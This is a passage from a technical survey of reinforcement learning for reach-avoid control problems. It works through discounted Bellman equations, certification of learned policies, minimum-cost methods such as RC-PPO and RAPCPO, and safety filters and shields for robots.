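They interpret $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at the current step, in which case only the current margins count. Each pass now multiplies the difference between any two guesses by at most $\gamma$, so the equation has exactly one solution. For the stranded robot, the solution is 2.5, which is correct.

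The learning rule keeps a number $Q(s,u)$ for each state and action. After each observed transition to $s'$ it moves that number a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to a new target:

$$Q(s,u)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,u)+\alpha\Big[(1-\gamma)\max\{l,g\}+\gamma\max\big\{g,\min\{l,\min_{u'}Q(s',u')\}\big\}\Big],$$

with both margins taken at $s$. (The paper's convergence proposition prints a maximum over $u'$, which must be a slip, since the equation it is meant to solve has a minimum.) With finitely many states and actions, enough exploration and a suitably decreasing $\alpha$, the numbers converge to the exact discounted solution.

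The discounted set, where $V_\gamma\le 0$, lies inside the true reach-avoid set. $V$ is a minimum over options that include stopping immediately, so $\max\{l,g\}$ is never smaller than $V$. Discounting mixes in this term, which can raise a state's value but not lower it. A larger $\gamma$ mixes in less of it, so the set grows with $\gamma$. The set approaches the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided the true set has an interior and $V$ is not flat at zero along its boundary.

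In the corridor without the obstacle, the value one cell from the goal at $\gamma=0.9$ is $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-0.5)=-0.40$. The next two values are calculated the same way.

| Cells from the goal | $l$ | True value | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.21 | −0.47 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.44 |

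With $\gamma = 0.9$, the method leaves out the third cell, even though the robot can drive to the goal from there. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it includes all three cells. If the corridor continues in the same way, the discounted set extends 9 cells from the goal at $\gamma = 0.99$, 31 at 0.999 and 99 at 0.9999, so cutting $1-\gamma$ by a factor of ten extends the set only about threefold.

A discount factor close to 1 also slows learning. Reducing an initial error a hundredfold can take 44 passes at 0.9 and about 46,000 at 0.9999. Hsu and colleagues found that a network could not learn the values well if training started at 0.99, so in several experiments they started at 0.8 and halved the gap to 1 after every 5% of training.

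The containment result does not hold for avoidance alone. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Fisac and colleagues introduced a similar discount for that problem in 2019. In their version, a run that ends early counts as safe if it has not hit anything yet, so the discount makes states where a crash is unavoidable look safer than they are. With $g=-1$ before a crash, $g=1$ after it and $\gamma=0.9$, a state seven steps before an unavoidable crash has a value of −0.04 and is classified as safe. In the reach-avoid version, a run that ends early counts as a failure unless it is already at the goal, so the discount errs toward caution.

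### What the trained networks got wrong

For the point particle, Hsu and colleagues stored the values in a table of 81 by 241 cells. The discounted sets stayed inside the true set and grew towards it, in line with the theorem. When they replaced the table with a neural network, the sets were still mostly too small but had some errors near the boundary.

The next experiments used systems with more state variables. A *Dubins car*, which drives at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight, had to reach an inner circle without leaving an outer one. In the lunar lander task, a spacecraft with three engines had to reach a target area without touching the ground or leaving the screen. In the pursuit game, one Dubins car tried to reach the inner circle while another tried to catch it. The Bellman equation for this game takes a maximum over the pursuer's actions, because a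 higher value is better for the pursuer.

For each system, they compared the sign of the network's value with the outcome of running the learned policy in simulation. A *false success* is a state where the network predicts a safe arrival but the policy fails. A *false failure* is the reverse.

| System | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car, tighter turns | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
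| Dubins car, wider turns | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| Pursuit game | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The false-success rate would have been zero if the networks had solved the discounted equation exactly and acted on the solution. The containment theorem applies to the exact solution, which a network only approximates. If an error pushes the value just below zero at a state from which the goal cannot be reached safely, that state becomes a false success. Discounting makes the set conservative, which could absorb small errors, but this margin shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where the set becomes useful.

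A small training error does not guarantee accurate values either. If the two sides of the discounted equation differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, the standard contraction bound puts the values within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the exact ones. At $\gamma=0.9999$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 allows errors of up to 10. The bound also depends on the largest difference over all states, while training controls only an average over sampled states.

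Hsu and colleagues therefore ignore the network's value and use only its policy. To judge a starting state, they simulate the policy from there and accept the state only if the run reaches the goal safely. With an exact simulator, this guarantees no false successes, however badly the network has learned. False failures, which are starts from which a better policy would have succeeded, remained at 4.8% and 2.5% for the two Dubins cars. The same check can run while a robot operates, as part of a safety filter.

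When the policy faces an opponent, a simulated run tests it only against the opponent in the simulator. In the pursuit game, the researchers took 500 starts from which the evading car had beaten the learned pursuer, then replaced that pursuer with a search over all $3^{10}$ sequences of ten steering commands. In 33% of these starts, some sequence beat the evading car. The learned pursuer tended to chase directly, while a winning sequence might block the way to the goal. In one case, the winning sequence began with an odd turn that led to a combination of positions rarely seen in training, where the network's values were inaccurate.

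### A discount that leaves the set unchanged

Li and colleagues move the discount so that it no longer shrinks the reach-avoid set. In the sign convention used here, their equation is

$$V_\gamma(s)=\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min\big\{l(s),\;\gamma\min_u\max_d V_\gamma(s'_{u,d})\big\}\Big\},$$

where $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind, that takes its worst value within known limits. The discount multiplies margins at later steps by a positive number, and this cannot change their sign. The set where $V_\gamma<0$ is therefore exactly the reach-avoid set for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and the equation is still a contraction. In the corridor at $\gamma=0.9$, the three cells have values of −0.45, −0.41 and −0.36, so all of them count as successes.

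In practice, a network has to distinguish the value 50 cells from the goal, about −0.003, from the stranded robot's value of exactly 0. Li and colleagues found that when $\gamma$ was small, numerical errors made the sets too small. A large $\gamma$ can make the value function jump between neighbouring states, and networks fit jumps badly. No jumps occur if $\gamma L < 1$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two neighbouring states. Li and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ in both of their main experiments. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proves a similar exactness result for simpler reachability problems and leaves reach-avoid to future work.

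Chenevert and colleagues use this form of the discount in their two-step reach-avoid-stay method. They tested it on a simulated air taxi with 18 state variables and on a tractor that has to pull up beside a moving harvester. An ordinary reach-avoid policy learned to arrive as fast as possible. It reached the goal region safely in 98.9% of taxi runs and 100% of tractor runs, but it stayed there in none of the taxi runs and only 73.5% of the tractor runs. The two-step method arrived and stayed in 93.0% of taxi runs and 99.3% of tractor runs. Errors in its first network, which learns where staying is possible, grow in the second.

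### From one start to its whole neighbourhood

Simulated runs check one starting state at a time, but an initial set usually contains infinitely many. Li and colleagues close the gaps with a calculation after training. They simulate the learned policy from a state $\bar x_0$ without disturbances and record its actions. They then bound how far any run with the same actions can drift from the simulated one, if it starts within a distance $\varepsilon_x$ of $\bar x_0$ and meets disturbances no larger than $\varepsilon_d$:

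$$\Delta_t=L_x^{\,t}\,\varepsilon_x+\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}L_x^{\,\tau}L_d\,\varepsilon_d .$$

Here $L_x$ and $L_d$ limit how much one step can amplify a difference in the state and in the disturbance. If the simulated run reaches the goal and its margins are large enough to absorb this drift at every step, the recorded actions succeed from every starting state in the neighbourhood. Without disturbances, a neighbourhood of radius 0.1 widens to 0.12 over 15 steps if $L_x$ is 1.01, but to 0.42 if $L_x$ is 1.1, so the bound can quickly become too loose to prove anything. A second version of the check uses convex optimisation to get tighter bounds, but needs more computation.

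They tested this on a drone that had to overtake another before a gate, and on a car that had to overtake with oncoming traffic. These systems have 12 and 10 state variables, respectively. The table gives the success rates of their policy and two Lagrangian methods in simulated runs with random disturbances.

| Task and source of the starts | DDPG-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | Li and colleagues |
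|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, learned set | 62.8% | 80.1% | 88.9% |
| Drone, certified set | 96.7% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Car, learned set | 94.3% | 91.5% | 99.2% |
| Car, certified set | 91.1% | 88.5% | 100% |

Even with the improved discount, about one in nine of the drone starts that the network accepted ended in failure, while none of the certified starts did. With real drones, overtaking succeeded from all 50 certified starts the researchers tried, after they excluded a few crashes caused by weak batteries and motion-tracking failures.

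The certificate is a proof for every starting state in the neighbourhood, provided the model and the disturbance limits are correct. One check takes about a tenth of a second or less, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. But the number of neighbourhoods needed to cover an initial set grows exponentially, so large initial sets have the same scaling problem as grids.

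### Disturbances that are random, not hostile

Planning for the worst disturbance can rule out almost every starting state. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the one-dimensional system of Li and colleagues. The noise is usually small but can be as large as four standard deviations. If it always takes its worst value, the system can never reach the goal from outside the goal set. When the noise is drawn at random, the system succeeds from many states with high probability.

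Averaging the worst-moment score over random outcomes does not solve this, because the average is a poor measure of the size of the risk. An action with a 1% chance of a crash worth +1 and a 99% chance of a state worth −0.5 averages −0.485, and the negative sign would certify it. Fontanari and colleagues instead train a network to estimate the probability of success. The training target is 1 in the goal region, 0 in the unsafe set, and the network's current estimate for the next state everywhere else. Because they use no discount, they have to assume that every run eventually ends in one of the two regions. Otherwise, the stranded robot's equation would again hold for any value.

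Fontanari and colleagues compared their network with Li and colleagues' method on drone racing and on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. For each of 1,000 states per system, they ran the policy 4,000 times to determine whether its success probability was above 99%. On drone racing, their network made fewer false-success errors, and Li and colleagues' method could match it only with a stricter threshold that wrongly rejected over 6% of states. Li and colleagues' method assumes the worst disturbance, so it is expected to reject too many states in such a test. Its false successes are more surprising, because a policy that succeeds from a state under the worst disturbance should also succeed under a random one. For the hopping robot, Fontanari and colleagues suspect that the learned disturbance was not the worst possible.

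Their method evaluates a given policy but does not yet improve it. On the hopping robot, it took about eight and a half hours, compared with six minutes for the competing method. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) addresses how to find a policy. It proves that the probability of reaching the goal before a deadline, without entering the unsafe set first, equals the expected sum of rewards in a suitably constructed problem.

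### Training when some starts may be hopeless

An exact solution of the Bellman equation is correct at every state, but a neural network is most accurate at the states it has trained on most. Elsewhere it can be wrong, as the odd turn in the pursuit game shows. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, So and colleagues' method for starting states from which success may be impossible, therefore trains more on the difficult ones.

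Let $\theta$ stand for a starting state together with anything else that stays fixed during a run, such as the grip of the road. Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be 0 if the policy $\pi$ stays safe from there and −1 if it fails. In these symbols, the method's objective is

$$\max_{\Theta'\subseteq\Theta}|\Theta'|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_\pi\min_{\theta\in\Theta'}J(\pi,\theta)=0 .$$

Here $J$ is an ordinary sum of rewards, with a reward of −1 at the first unsafe state, where the run ends. So and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, the best value of $J$ is 0 at exactly the states that Hamilton-Jacobi analysis classes as safe. They can therefore use PPO instead of a special algorithm for the worst moment of a run. But unlike a margin, $J$ does not measure how close a run comes to the unsafe set, so a run that barely avoids it and one that stays far away both score 0.

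Training repeats the following steps:

1. The learner collects runs with the current policy. It draws 88% of the starts from those that a classifier marks as unsolved, 10% from a rehearsal list and 2% from the original distribution.
2. PPO updates the policy on these runs.
3. Every start from which a run stayed safe goes on a permanent list of solved starts.
4. The classifier trains on a mixture of solved starts and recent runs.
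5. A second classifier predicts where the current policy will fail. The solved start with the worst prediction joins the rehearsal list.

The mixture in the fourth step deals with the fact that a failure may only mean that the policy is still bad. Let $p_D$ be the density of the solved starts, $\rho$ the density of starts in recent runs, and $p_\pi$ the probability that the current policy succeeds. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples comes from the solved list, the ideal classifier gives a start the score

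$$\frac{\alpha\,p_D(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,p_\pi(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)}{\alpha\,p_D(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,\rho(\theta)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and equal densities, if an earlier policy solved a start but the current policy always fails from it, the ideal classifier gives that start 0.5, which just meets the threshold for "solved". With recent runs alone, it would give 0. A hopeless start always gets 0, because no policy succeeds from it and it never enters the list. The ideal classifier therefore never accepts one, though a trained network only approximates the ideal.

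A solvable start that no policy has solved yet also gets the label 0, so the learner keeps practising on it. This wastes some effort on unsolvable starts, which get the same label, but it lets the solved region grow. In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. The classifier soon marked the flat ground as solved, and by the middle of training about a third of the starts were in the gap. The robot eventually learned to stay safe there.

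So and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the search among unsolved starts, the policy handled far fewer difficult starts. Without rehearsal, training became unstable and the policy began to fail from starts it had previously solved. A curiosity bonus, which rewards visits to unfamiliar states, helped a standard method slightly, but its coverage remained far below that of the full method.

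In most of these tasks, "safe" means safe for 1,000 steps, which does not prove that a policy can stay safe forever. The evidence would be stronger for a reach-avoid task, because in a deterministic system a run that reaches the goal safely shows that its starting state is safe. One task comes close to reach-avoid, since a lander fails if it hits an obstacle, leaves the screen or runs out of fuel, and so can survive only by landing on a platform. The method had the highest success rate on this task, where the policy received only camera-style images and a fuel reading. Random disturbances would be harder to include, because one successful run would no longer show that a starting state is safe.

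## Minimising cost when reaching and avoiding are requirements

Many policies can meet the same reach-avoid requirement. A delivery drone may reach its landing pad safely by flying against the wind or by drifting with it, but one flight uses far more of the battery. Reach-avoid Q-learning ignores this difference because its score measures only distances to the goal and the obstacles. If energy use were added as a term in a weighted sum, a large enough saving could again outweigh a collision. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the requirement as a strict condition and minimise cost only among the policies that meet it.

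### Reward where safety is possible

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, treat starting states differently depending on whether any policy can stay safe from them. Let $S_f$ be the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. Let $V_g^\pi(s)$ be the largest value that the safety margin $g$, which is positive in the unsafe set, takes on the trajectory from $s$. Their method, RCRL, aims to solve

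$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[V^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\in S_f}-V_g^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\notin S_f}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^\pi(s)\le 0\;\text{ for every start } s\in S_f,$$

where $V^\pi$ is the usual expected sum of rewards. From a start in $S_f$, the policy must never enter the unsafe set, and it should collect as much reward as it can within that limit. From any other start a violation is certain, so the aim is only to keep the worst violation small.

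The designer does not know $S_f$ in advance, and the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes finding it as the main challenge. RCRL avoids needing $S_f$ in advance by using a network to represent a separate Lagrange multiplier for each start. A multiplier grows as long as the worst violation from its start is positive. For a start outside $S_f$, the worst violation is always positive, so the multiplier climbs to a preset cap and the reward has little effect on the policy there. For a start inside $S_f$, the multiplier can settle once the policy is safe. Yu and colleagues prove that the solution approaches that of the original problem as the cap grows.

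They also prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, finitely many states and actions, and critics that learn much faster than the policy, which learns much faster than the multipliers. Continuous systems with neural networks do not meet all these conditions. The learned safety value uses Fisac and colleagues' discount, which can make a state look safe when entering the unsafe set is already unavoidable.

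In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond a permitted corridor 1 m high. With RCRL's policy, the drone never left the corridor and followed the circle closely inside it. A policy trained with a hand-designed barrier function also kept the drone safe, but only moved it horizontally. Policies trained with a cost limit or a fixed penalty earned more reward by leaving the corridor. RCRL had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the safe region.

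Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in the worst-violation measure. Suppose a robot starts inside a hazard with a violation of 3. In one run it leaves at once, and in another it stays inside forever with violations of 2. Both runs score 3, so RCRL does not favour the first. Their method, RESPO, uses the discounted sum of violations, which is lower for the first run. They prove for deterministic systems that, with a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to the safe region whenever some policy can.

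RESPO also allows for chance. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a state is in $S_f$ with $\phi^*(s)$, the probability that the safest policy enters the unsafe set at some point. The objective becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[V^\pi(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s))-V^\pi_{\text{viol}}(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big],$$

where $V^\pi_{\text{viol}}$ is the expected discounted sum of violations. This sum must also be zero with probability $1-\phi^*(s)$. At a state where the safest policy has a 20% risk, reward has a weight of 0.8 and violations a weight of 0.2.

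A network estimates $\phi^*$. Its training target is 1 in the unsafe set and, elsewhere, $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next state. This discount makes the network underestimate the risk of distant collisions. If the network learns too fast, it measures the risk of the current policy, which may still be poor. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier can become very large before the estimate is useful. Ganai and colleagues tried both and got overly cautious policies with low reward.

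Across Safety Gym and two other benchmark suites, RESPO generally earned the highest reward among the safety methods while keeping violations low. On a button-pressing task, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO with a Lagrangian cost limit of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward.

RCRL and RESPO include the goal only in the reward, so a policy that stops safely before reaching it satisfies every constraint.

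### A cost budget inside the state

So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, make arrival a constraint as well. For a deterministic system with a cost $c$ for each step, they want the policy and arrival time $T$ that solve

$$\min_{\pi,T}\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in G,\quad s_t\notin U\;\text{ for all } t\le T .$$

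Their method, RC-PPO, turns this into a plain reaching problem by adding two numbers to the state. The first is a collision marker $y$, which is −1 until the system enters the unsafe set and +1 from then on. The second is the remaining budget $z$, which starts at a chosen value $z_0$ and falls by the cost of every step. The target margin $l$, which is negative in the goal region, becomes an extended margin:

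$$\hat l(s,y,z)=\max\{\,l(s),\;C\,y,\;-z\,\},$$

where $C$ is a positive constant. The extended margin is zero or below only if the system is in the goal region, has never entered the unsafe set and has not overspent.

For example, take the corridor from the Q-learning section, where the goal is three cells away. Suppose the three moves cost 2, 3 and 1, the starting budget is 7 and $C=2.5$.

| Step | Target margin $l$ | Marker $y$ | Budget left $z$ | Extended margin $\hat l$ |
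|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | −1 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The run reaches the extended goal at step 3. If there were an obstacle in the last cell before the goal, the marker would switch to +1 at step 2 and stay there, so the extended margin on arrival would be 2.5. If the starting budget were 5, the robot would arrive with −1 left and an extended margin of 1. The run costs 6, so a budget of 6 is just enough.

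So, Ge and Fan prove that, in general, a run reaches the extended goal exactly when it reaches the original goal without a collision and costs no more than the budget $z_0$. The minimum cost from a given state is therefore the smallest budget with which some policy can reach the extended goal. If a slower run through the same corridor cost only 4, the smallest sufficient budget would be 4.

So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already used such a budget for systems that must settle in a goal region and avoid obstacles forever. The budget is the variable $z$ in the *epigraph form*, a standard device in optimisation that replaces "minimise $J$" with "minimise $z$ subject to $J\le z$". Because the budget has the same units as cost, a designer can guess its range more easily than a Lagrange multiplier's. It also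 leaves the scale of the training updates unchanged, whereas a multiplier that must rule out every violation can grow so large that training becomes unstable.

### How RC-PPO trains and what it saves

RC-PPO trains in two phases. In the first, it draws a random starting budget for each run and gives the remaining budget to the policy as an input, so the policy learns to act with both small and large budgets. On a pendulum task, the policy saved energy but never reached the goal when the budget was small, and reached it quickly but at high cost when the budget was large. In the second phase, the method fixes the policy to its most likely action in each state and refines the value function. It then searches for the smallest budget whose value is zero or below. A second network can learn these budgets in advance, so the controller doesn't have to search while it runs.

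The method uses Hsu and colleagues' discount, which makes it slightly too strict about budgets. In the corridor example with $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value drops to zero only if about 0.05 units of budget are left on arrival, so the smallest accepted budget is 6.05 instead of 6. Ge and Fan prove that the method still accepts every successful run if the discount factor is large enough and the extended margin is always clearly below zero on success. They set $l$ to −300 in the goal region to keep the margin below zero. But the extended margin also includes $-z$, which is close to zero when the budget is only just sufficient, so some error can remain.

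The experiments compared RC-PPO with other methods on six simulated tasks: a pendulum, a Safety Gym robot, a hopping robot, a running robot, a fixed-wing aircraft and a quadrotor that flies between buildings in the wind. The other methods were PPO and SAC with fixed penalty weights, Stooke and colleagues' Lagrangian method with three cost limits, RESPO, and a method that learns only to reach goals. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the other methods rarely reached it. With an extra reward for progress, the best of them reached the goal about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower.

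The pendulum results show where the saving comes from. RC-PPO and six of its rivals reached the upright position in every run. RC-PPO's average cost was 35.3, while the rivals' costs ranged from 92.0 for RESPO to 228.3. RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy gradually, which took longer but needed less effort. (The saving over RESPO here is 62%, so the headline figure of 57% presumably averages the runs differently.)

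The pendulum task has no unsafe set, so it tests only reaching and cost. The advantage also shrank when So, Ge and Fan added noise to the actions. With strong noise, RC-PPO's cost rose to 132.9, about 12% below the lowest cost of any other method tested. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics, so it doesn't cover this case. Another weakness is that two policies that both miss the goal can have the same value even if only one of them crashes.

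### Whether a weighted sum could do as well

According to So, Ge and Fan, the saving comes from the way they pose the problem, not from badly tuned competing methods. They give an example with two equally likely starts. From A, a robot can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The best policy goes to the lower-cost goal when it starts at A, and goes to the goal rather than giving up when it starts at B.

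Suppose the reward is 10 for the cheaper goal from A and 20 for each of the other two goals. If the learner maximises reward minus $w$ times cost, it takes the cheaper goal from A only if $w$ is above 1, and goes to the goal from B only if $w$ is below 2/3, so no weight produces the best policy from both starts. Limiting the average cost to 20, which is the best policy's average, also fails, because the learner earns more reward by always taking the expensive goal from A and giving up a third of the time from B.

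This example depends on the unequal rewards. If every goal had a reward of 100, any weight between 0 and 3.3 would produce the best policy from both starts. In a deterministic problem without discounting, where costs are never negative, giving every goal the same reward is enough if that reward exceeds the largest weighted cost of reaching a goal. The designer can choose the reward from an upper bound on that cost, without knowing the best policy.

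Learning from such a reward may still be hard, so Ge and Fan trained PPO with 75 combinations of reward weights. RC-PPO achieved a better balance of cost and reach rate than any of them. But every combination included a penalty for each step before arrival, which favours fast runs over low-cost ones. The search therefore doesn't show whether a goal reward minus cost, without that penalty, would have done as well.

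### Success with probability at least p

Pan and colleagues extend the minimum-cost problem to systems with random disturbances. Let $P^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches the goal from $s$ without entering the unsafe set first. Let $S_p$ be the set of states from which some policy can make this probability at least $p$. They want to solve

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[V^\pi_{\text{cost}}(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\in S_p}-P^\pi(s)\,\mathbf 1_{s\notin S_p}\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad P^\pi(s)\ge p\;\text{ for every } s\in S_p ,$$

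where $V^\pi_{\text{cost}}$ is the expected discounted cost. The policy should save cost only where it can achieve the required probability. Elsewhere, it should make success as likely as possible.

The learner cannot compute $P^\pi$ exactly, so it must estimate it. A direct approach uses Fontanari and colleagues' training target, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, but multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma$. The resulting estimate never exceeds the true probability. However, only reaching the goal gives informative feedback, so a robot that rarely gets there learns little.

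Their method, RAPCPO, uses a *clamped Bellman operator* instead:

$$V(s)=\max\big\{g(s),\;\min\{l(s),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\}\big\}.$$

Here $g$ is $M$ in the unsafe set and $-M$ everywhere else, for some positive constant $M$. The target margin $l$ is $-M$ in the goal region and positive elsewhere, where it can grow with distance from the goal to give the learner more guidance. In the equation, $g$ sets a floor and $l$ a ceiling on the discounted average of the next values. The operator is a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution.

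Pan and colleagues prove that wherever $V(s)$ is negative, $-V(s)/M$ is a lower bound on the probability of success. They call any such lower bound a *reach-avoid probability certificate*. The reasoning is easiest to follow with $u(s)=\max\{0,-V(s)/M\}$:

1. In the goal region $V=-M$, so $u=1$.
2. In the unsafe set $V$ is positive, so $u=0$.
3. At any other state with a negative value, neither clamp applies. The ceiling $l$ is positive, and the discounted average always stays above the floor of $-M$. Therefore $V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, which gives $u(s)\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[u(s')]$.
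4. At the remaining states $u=0$, so the same inequality holds.

Applying this inequality step by step until the run ends gives

$$u(s)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\,\mathbf 1_{\text{success}}\big]\;\le\;P^\pi(s),$$

where $T$ is the arrival step and failed runs count as zero. The second inequality holds because $\gamma^T$ is never above 1.

The bound can be loose even over a single step. Suppose a robot's next step takes it to the goal with probability 90% and into an obstacle with probability 10%. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is $0.99\times(-0.9M+0.1M)=-0.792M$, so the bound guarantees only a 79% chance of reaching the goal. The direct approach would give 89%, because it counts a collision as 0, whereas the clamped operator counts it as $M$, which offsets some of the successes.

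### Discounting and the compensation factor

The bound gets much weaker on long runs. A policy that always arrives safely after exactly 200 steps succeeds with probability 100%, but the bound is only $0.99^{200}\approx13\%$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and about 82% at $\gamma=0.999$. If the required probability is 50%, a policy that always succeeds would still miss the threshold if it took 69 or more steps at $\gamma=0.99$, or 693 or more at $\gamma=0.999$.

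RAPCPO therefore divides the bound by a *compensation factor*, the average discount over successful runs:

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{-V(s)}{M\,\phi(s)},\qquad \phi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\mid\text{success}\big].$$

For the 200-step policy, $\phi$ is also 0.13, so the estimate returns to 100%. A separate network learns $\phi$ only from successful runs. If a run reaches the goal at step $T$, the training target for the state at step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}$.

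Pan and colleagues say that the compensated value is not a certified probability bound. With exact values, it would be a lower bound. Since $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T\mathbf 1_{\text{success}}]=\phi(s)P^\pi(s)$, the inequality above gives $u(s)\le\phi(s)P^\pi(s)$, and dividing by $\phi(s)$ gives $u(s)/\phi(s)\le P^\pi(s)$. But in training, networks approximate both $V$ and $\phi$, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

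Suppose a policy arrives after 200 steps with probability 40% and otherwise gets stuck without a collision. The exact uncompensated bound is about 5.4%. If the network's $\phi$ is half the true value, the compensated estimate is 80%, and the state wrongly passes a 50% threshold. This could happen if the policy has recently become faster and the network for $\phi$ still reflects the slower one. Even dividing by the true $\phi$, about 0.13, multiplies any error in $V/M$ by about 7.5. Without compensation, the theorem still covers only the exact solution, not a network's approximation.

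During training, RAPCPO uses $\hat p$ to classify states as meeting the threshold or not. At states that meet it, RAPCPO updates the policy to lower cost and raise the chance of success. If the two updates conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other. At all other states, it updates the policy only to raise the chance of success. This procedure doesn't enforce the constraint at every update. Under conditions similar to RCRL's, Pan and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for the approximate objective built on $\hat p$. The proof does not show that this policy's true success probability is at least $p$.

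### What RAPCPO achieved in simulation

In the main experiments, Pan and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 and the discount factor to 0.999. The hopping and running robots had 10% random noise in their actions, while the other tasks were deterministic. The table compares the reach rates of RAPCPO and a version that uses the direct approach, both with compensation. It also gives average costs over all runs, including failures, for RAPCPO and two competing methods.

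| Task | Reach rate, direct approach | Reach rate, RAPCPO | Cost, RC-PPO | Cost, Sauté | Cost, RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym robot | 45.3% | 78.2% | 108.3 | 73.6 | 61.5 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 47.1% | 87.6% | 56.7 | 44.2 | 36.8 |
| Hopping robot | 32.2% | 94.3% | 65.2 | 56.9 | 43.2 |
| Running robot | 43.9% | 79.9% | 71.5 | 51.4 | 42.7 |

RAPCPO's costs were 34% to 43% lower than RC-PPO's. After equal training, RAPCPO's reach rates were 78% for the Safety Gym robot and 89% for the aircraft, compared with 62% and 74% for RC-PPO. Sauté's costs were low, but its policies often stayed somewhere safe without reaching the goal. Removing RAPCPO's compensation factor raised costs. Without it, the estimated chance of success is too low on long runs, so fewer states pass the threshold and training does less to reduce cost.

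The reach rates are averages over test runs, so they do not show that the policy has at least a 50% chance of success from every start where such a chance is achievable.

The threshold $p$ also did not directly determine the reach rate. With $p=0$, the hopping robot hardly moved, which kept its cost very low. Values between 0.1 and 0.7 gave high reach rates at moderate cost. At 0.8 and above, the cost rose sharply while the reach rate improved only slightly.

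## Training and running a policy behind a safety filter

Most of the learned policies described so far act directly on a network's output, so an error in the network can cause a collision. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks each action before the system carries it out. At every time step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter tests whether the system could still stay safe after taking it.
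3. If so, the system takes the action. Otherwise the filter replaces it with a safe one, usually from a *backup policy*, whose only task is to bring the system to a known safe condition.

Suppose the car, which can brake at 5 m/s², drives towards the wall at 10 m/s, in steps of 0.1 s, and its policy never brakes. At this speed, the car needs 10 m to stop. When it is 11.5 m from the wall, the filter allows another step because that leaves 10.5 m. The next step would leave only 9.5 m, so the filter brakes instead. It keeps braking until the speed is 4.5 m/s, when there is just enough room for one more step without braking. It then brakes until the car stops 5 cm from the wall.

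This filter works because it uses an exact formula for the stopping distance. Most robots have no such formula, so their filters need another way to check whether the robot can still stay safe.

### Shields on finite models

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced filters of this kind to reinforcement learning as *shields*. Building a shield requires safety rules and a rough finite-state model of the environment. The method combines these into a game in which the system picks actions and the environment picks the worst response the model allows. It finds all the states from which the system can avoid ever breaking a rule. The shield then permits exactly the actions that keep the system in these states, whichever response the environment picks.

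One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres while nothing flows out. Even this small problem produces a game with 602 states.

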